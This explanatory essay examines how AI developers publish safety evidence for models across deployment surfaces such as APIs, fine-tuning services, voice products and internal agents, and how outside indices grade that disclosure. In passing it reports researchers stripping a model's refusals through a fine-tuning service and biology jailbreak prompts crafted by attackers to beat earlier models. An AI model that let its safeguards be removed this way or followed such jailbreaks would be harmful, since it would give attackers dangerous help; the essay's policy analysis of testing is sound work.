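AI safety experts criticized Meta's Llama 4 card in 2025. Fortune reported that it was about as long and detailed as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which an AI governance expert had called "meager". The documents for Meta's later model, Muse Spark, are more explicit about danger thresholds, scorecards and outside evaluations, according to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*. Such material helps a reader judge the decision to release a model, but it can't replace rates for each deployment surface. For downloadable weights, it also needs to be supported by a worst-case test.

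Chinese developers initially disclosed little about model safety. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed no published evaluation of biological or chemical risk for DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that DeepSeek could not withdraw after release.

Moonshot has since published more, including hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the filtered training data. Few Western developers have offered this comparison, but the scores don't cover what an attacker could do by training the released model further.

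### What the rules attach to

Early public commitments applied to model releases. According to Fortune (2025), companies voluntarily committed at the White House in 2023 to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for major new public models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google also promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. A company could meet such commitments by publishing one set of results for each model.

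A developer could also argue about which releases needed a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and in early April 2025 was still calling the card "forthcoming". Fortune reported that Google planned at the time to publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". A governance expert warned that versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity might then go unreported, although they can behave very differently from the original. Google's index has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and Google says in a footnote that it released the model "as an experimental model only".

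OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Yet GPT-4.1 was one of the few OpenAI models that customers could still fine-tune in 2026, and Murphy and colleagues had removed its refusals through the fine-tuning service. A reporting rule based on a model's capability can therefore exclude surfaces, such as fine-tuning, that give users unusually strong control over the model.

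The companies' own safety frameworks cover both a model's capabilities and the adequacy of its protections, which need different evidence. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in the version of 17 April, identifies capability levels at which models "without additional mitigations" could pose severe risk. These levels apply to the model, so one thorough capability test can be enough for every surface that uses the same weights and tools. Whether the protections are good enough depends on the deployment, so they need to be assessed separately for each one.

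OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly sets levels of dangerous capability, and once a model reaches one, OpenAI has to decide whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI concluded that they were for Astra's public launch. That judgement covers every public surface, including the API interface that lacks the new monitor, so the supporting evidence should cover the least protected surface too. The framework also requires safeguards inside OpenAI. Before making Astra widely available to staff as a coding agent, the company ran alignment tests that could block its use. The developer's inventory should include internal use, a deployment surface that customers don't see.

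OpenAI judged that neither GPT-Live voice model could plausibly reach a High level of danger "when operating without delegation", but users get the models with delegation. For that case, OpenAI relies on the safeguards of the models GPT-Live delegates to and on monitors that can end the call.

The documentation form in the European Commission's 2025 code of practice includes a list of a model's distribution routes and access levels, but does not require a test of each. A company could therefore complete the form with a single set of safety results. A regulator could still use the list to ask which routes the company had tested.

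### When a new surface leads to a new assessment

The GPT-Live voice models can't run code and have few tools of their own, and OpenAI says it will reassess the cybersecurity safeguards before it enables more. This trigger is sensible because it depends on a change in what users can do, so OpenAI can't avoid a new assessment by keeping the same model name.

OpenAI's other documents suggest a similar practice, though not a fixed rule. The *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (December 2025) covered a version made for the coding tool Codex and separated the protections trained into the model from those in the product. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", a new product made up of always-on agents that run on the existing Astra model. By late November, it also listed separate documents for GPT-Live-1.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra.

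Updating a card this way keeps related results together, but it can also make them harder to trace. A reader who saved the Astra card on its first day would have none of this later material. OpenAI dates each change at the top of the card, which other developers could easily copy. One of those changes corrects health scores that OpenAI had measured with the wrong settings.

### How outside indices grade disclosure

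Indices put some pressure on companies that publish little. In its July 2025 grid, the Future of Life Institute recorded how much detail each of seven companies gave about dangerous-capability tests, whether the results were quantitative, and whether they had human or AI baselines. It rated Anthropic's account of biological and chemical tests for Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed.

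The November edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) added Alibaba. It also noted that Anthropic had run its final round of tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers need this kind of detail to match a result to a product.

Both grids have one column per company, headed by a single model. This makes companies easy to compare but leaves no natural place to record that a developer tested its API but not its fine-tuning service. A company that wants a better grade therefore has reason to add detail about its main model before testing a second surface. The institute could change this incentive by adding a row for the share of a company's surfaces that have either their own result or a stated reason for not needing one.

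### The argument over a common format

Developers have a good case for choosing their own tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report from the Frontier Model Forum, calls the science "rapidly advancing" and presents its account as a snapshot of current practice. According to its system cards, OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores, and is replacing two of its three tests of advanced biological design. A rule that fixed the list of tests in 2025 would have kept companies producing results that were no longer very informative.

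New products also need new tests. For GPT-Live, OpenAI's red teamers looked at childlike voices, impersonation and attempts to identify a speaker. A template written for text chat would not have included these. Some details should stay private. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on Astra's safeguards because parts of it could help attackers.

When every company chooses its own tests, readers can't compare models from different companies, and sometimes can't compare models from the same company. OpenAI built several of its tests from cases that its older models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of requests, with no overlap between their failures. If the tester keeps only the requests on which the older model fails, the older model passes 0% of the test and the newer one passes 100%, although they are equally safe overall.

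This effect probably explains part of Astra's most dramatic result. On one set of biology jailbreaks, Astra refused 97.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts came from attackers instructed to beat past models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to test whether Astra's robustness carries over to new attackers. This helps check that Astra hasn't just learned one attacker's habits, but it doesn't make the comparison with Sol fair.

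A common minimum standard could let developers choose their tests and specify only how they describe each one. For every result, developers would fill in the same columns as the report table for Claude Opus 5, from the surface to the over-refusal rate, and explain how they chose the requests. OpenAI could have done this for GPT-Live in a few lines, without changing any tests or revealing anything useful to an attacker.

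Companies might treat such a minimum as all they need to do, but several of the documents described here already fall below it, and developers could still publish more. Small developers could reasonably mark more surfaces as "untested" than OpenAI or Google can. If they had to list those surfaces, customers would at least know which tests to run before building on one.
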